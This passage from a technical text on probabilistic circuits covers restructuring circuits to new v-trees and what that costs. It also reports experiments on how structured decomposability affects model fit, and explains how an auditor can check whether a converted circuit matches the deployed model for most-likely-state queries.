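2. For each group of variables in the new v-tree, find a set of hidden variables that makes the group independent of all the other variables.
3. Build the new circuit from the leaves up, with separate nodes for each combination of values of those hidden variables.

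The size of the new circuit depends on how many hidden variables the third stage must track together. Let n be the number of variables and h the largest number of product nodes that cover the same variables. The original circuit has up to about nh² edges. If the third stage must track three hidden variables at a time, the new circuit has about nh³. With n = 100 and h = 10, the circuit grows from about 10,000 edges to 100,000, ignoring constant factors. If the third stage must track all the hidden variables together, the size is exponential in n.

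The algorithm works well for some circuits in which every node covers a run of neighbouring variables, such as X3 to X7. Hidden Markov models have this form, and the algorithm can convert them to any v-tree whose groups are runs of neighbours in about nh³ operations. It can also efficiently reverse the variable order of an ordered binary decision diagram, although the result is a more general kind of circuit. Reversing the order therefore does not cause the hardness that arbitrary orders do.

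For other circuits of this kind, the bound is less useful. If the first circuit's v-tree has depth d, multiplying it by the second takes time at most proportional to the first circuit's size raised to the power 12d, times the second circuit's size. Even a perfectly balanced v-tree over 128 variables has depth 7, which makes the exponent 84.

Restructuring preserves determinism because each complete state of a deterministic circuit fixes all the hidden variables. For the same reason, it cannot make a nondeterministic circuit deterministic. Restructuring may make squared loss computable for two models that were not compatible, but computing exact KL divergence still requires both to be deterministic.

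The same method can also make a deep circuit shallow, with about log n levels, so that a graphics processor can evaluate more of it in parallel. The new size is again about nh³. An earlier general method had a bound of about n³h⁶. For n = 100 and h = 10, the earlier bound is about 10¹² and the new size is about 10⁵.

### The cost in model fit

Training a new circuit with the required property avoids conversion, but the property may prevent the circuit from fitting the data well. Developers usually measure fit by the average negative log-likelihood on held-out data. Lower values are better, and an increase of 0.1 means the model assigns about 10% less probability to a typical record.

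Zhao and colleagues measured how much a fixed v-tree can worsen a circuit's fit to data. They created two artificial sets of sequences, one where tokens depend on near neighbours and one where they depend on distant positions. They trained the same structured decomposable circuit with two arrangements of the variables, each suited to one of the datasets. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood per token.

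| Data | Circuit arranged for near neighbours | Circuit arranged for distant positions | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near neighbours | 3.16 | 6.28 | 3.02 |
| Distant positions | 6.30 | 3.14 | 3.02 |

The circuit almost matches the Transformer with the right arrangement, but gives a typical token about 23 times less probability with the wrong one. A developer who chooses a v-tree to make a query easy, for instance to match the circuit for a hospital's discharge rule, could therefore end up with a model that fits the data much worse if the data have a different structure.

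Zhao and colleagues also joined circuits with different v-trees under one sum node. The result still has exact marginals but is no longer structured decomposable. On a mixture of the two artificial datasets, the score improved from 6.22 for the best single circuit to 5.43 when they first trained each part separately, but only to 6.12 when they trained the whole mixture from the start. On real text, the score improved slightly, from 6.98 to 6.76, on a collection of questions about air travel and stayed at 6.53 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text. For the Penn Treebank, either structured decomposability does little to worsen the score or current training methods cannot exploit the freedom gained by dropping it.

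These experiments measure the effect of requiring structured decomposability, not determinism, and the exponential gaps concern specially constructed functions, so a hospital can't use either to predict how much fit it would lose by switching to a deterministic model of its patients. The developer can find out by training both kinds of circuit on the same data and comparing their scores on the same held-out records. The comparison should also report the circuits' sizes, because a deterministic circuit may match the other's fit only by being much larger. In the three-component example, deleting C and merging B and C both make the circuit deterministic, but deleting C lowers the score by 0.067 per record, while merging B and C does not lower it.

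Choi and Darwiche argue that, because MAP is not easy on a non-deterministic circuit, anyone who uses one should show that it has some other advantage, such as simpler training, a smaller size or a better fit.

### Which model the audit describes

An audit of a converted circuit may not describe the model in use. In 2016, Peharz and others proposed a fast procedure that makes any sum-product network deterministic by adding variables for its hidden choices. Choi and Darwiche point out that the new circuit represents a different function, so its most likely states do not generally yield those of the original. Adding the variable H to the three-component example had the same effect.

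The auditor should therefore ask whether the conversion was exact. Merging components that differ in one leaf, splitting on a variable, and restructuring the circuit all preserve the distribution, so a log of these steps is good evidence that it was. The auditor can also run the sampling test for identical distributions on the two circuits, although the test may miss differences in very rare states.

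An approximately converted circuit can still find candidates for the most likely state. The circuit in use assigns some probability to the converted circuit's most likely state, and that probability is a lower bound on the true maximum. The converted circuit's maximum plus the total variation distance between the two circuits is an upper bound. In the example with C deleted, the bounds are 0.40 and 0.742, and the true maximum is 0.51. If the auditor estimated the distance by sampling, the upper bound must allow for sampling error, and it fails with the same probability as the estimate.

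The developer can avoid the mismatch by deploying the converted circuit. The audit then applies to the model that makes the decisions, but any loss of fit from the conversion affects the people those decisions are about.
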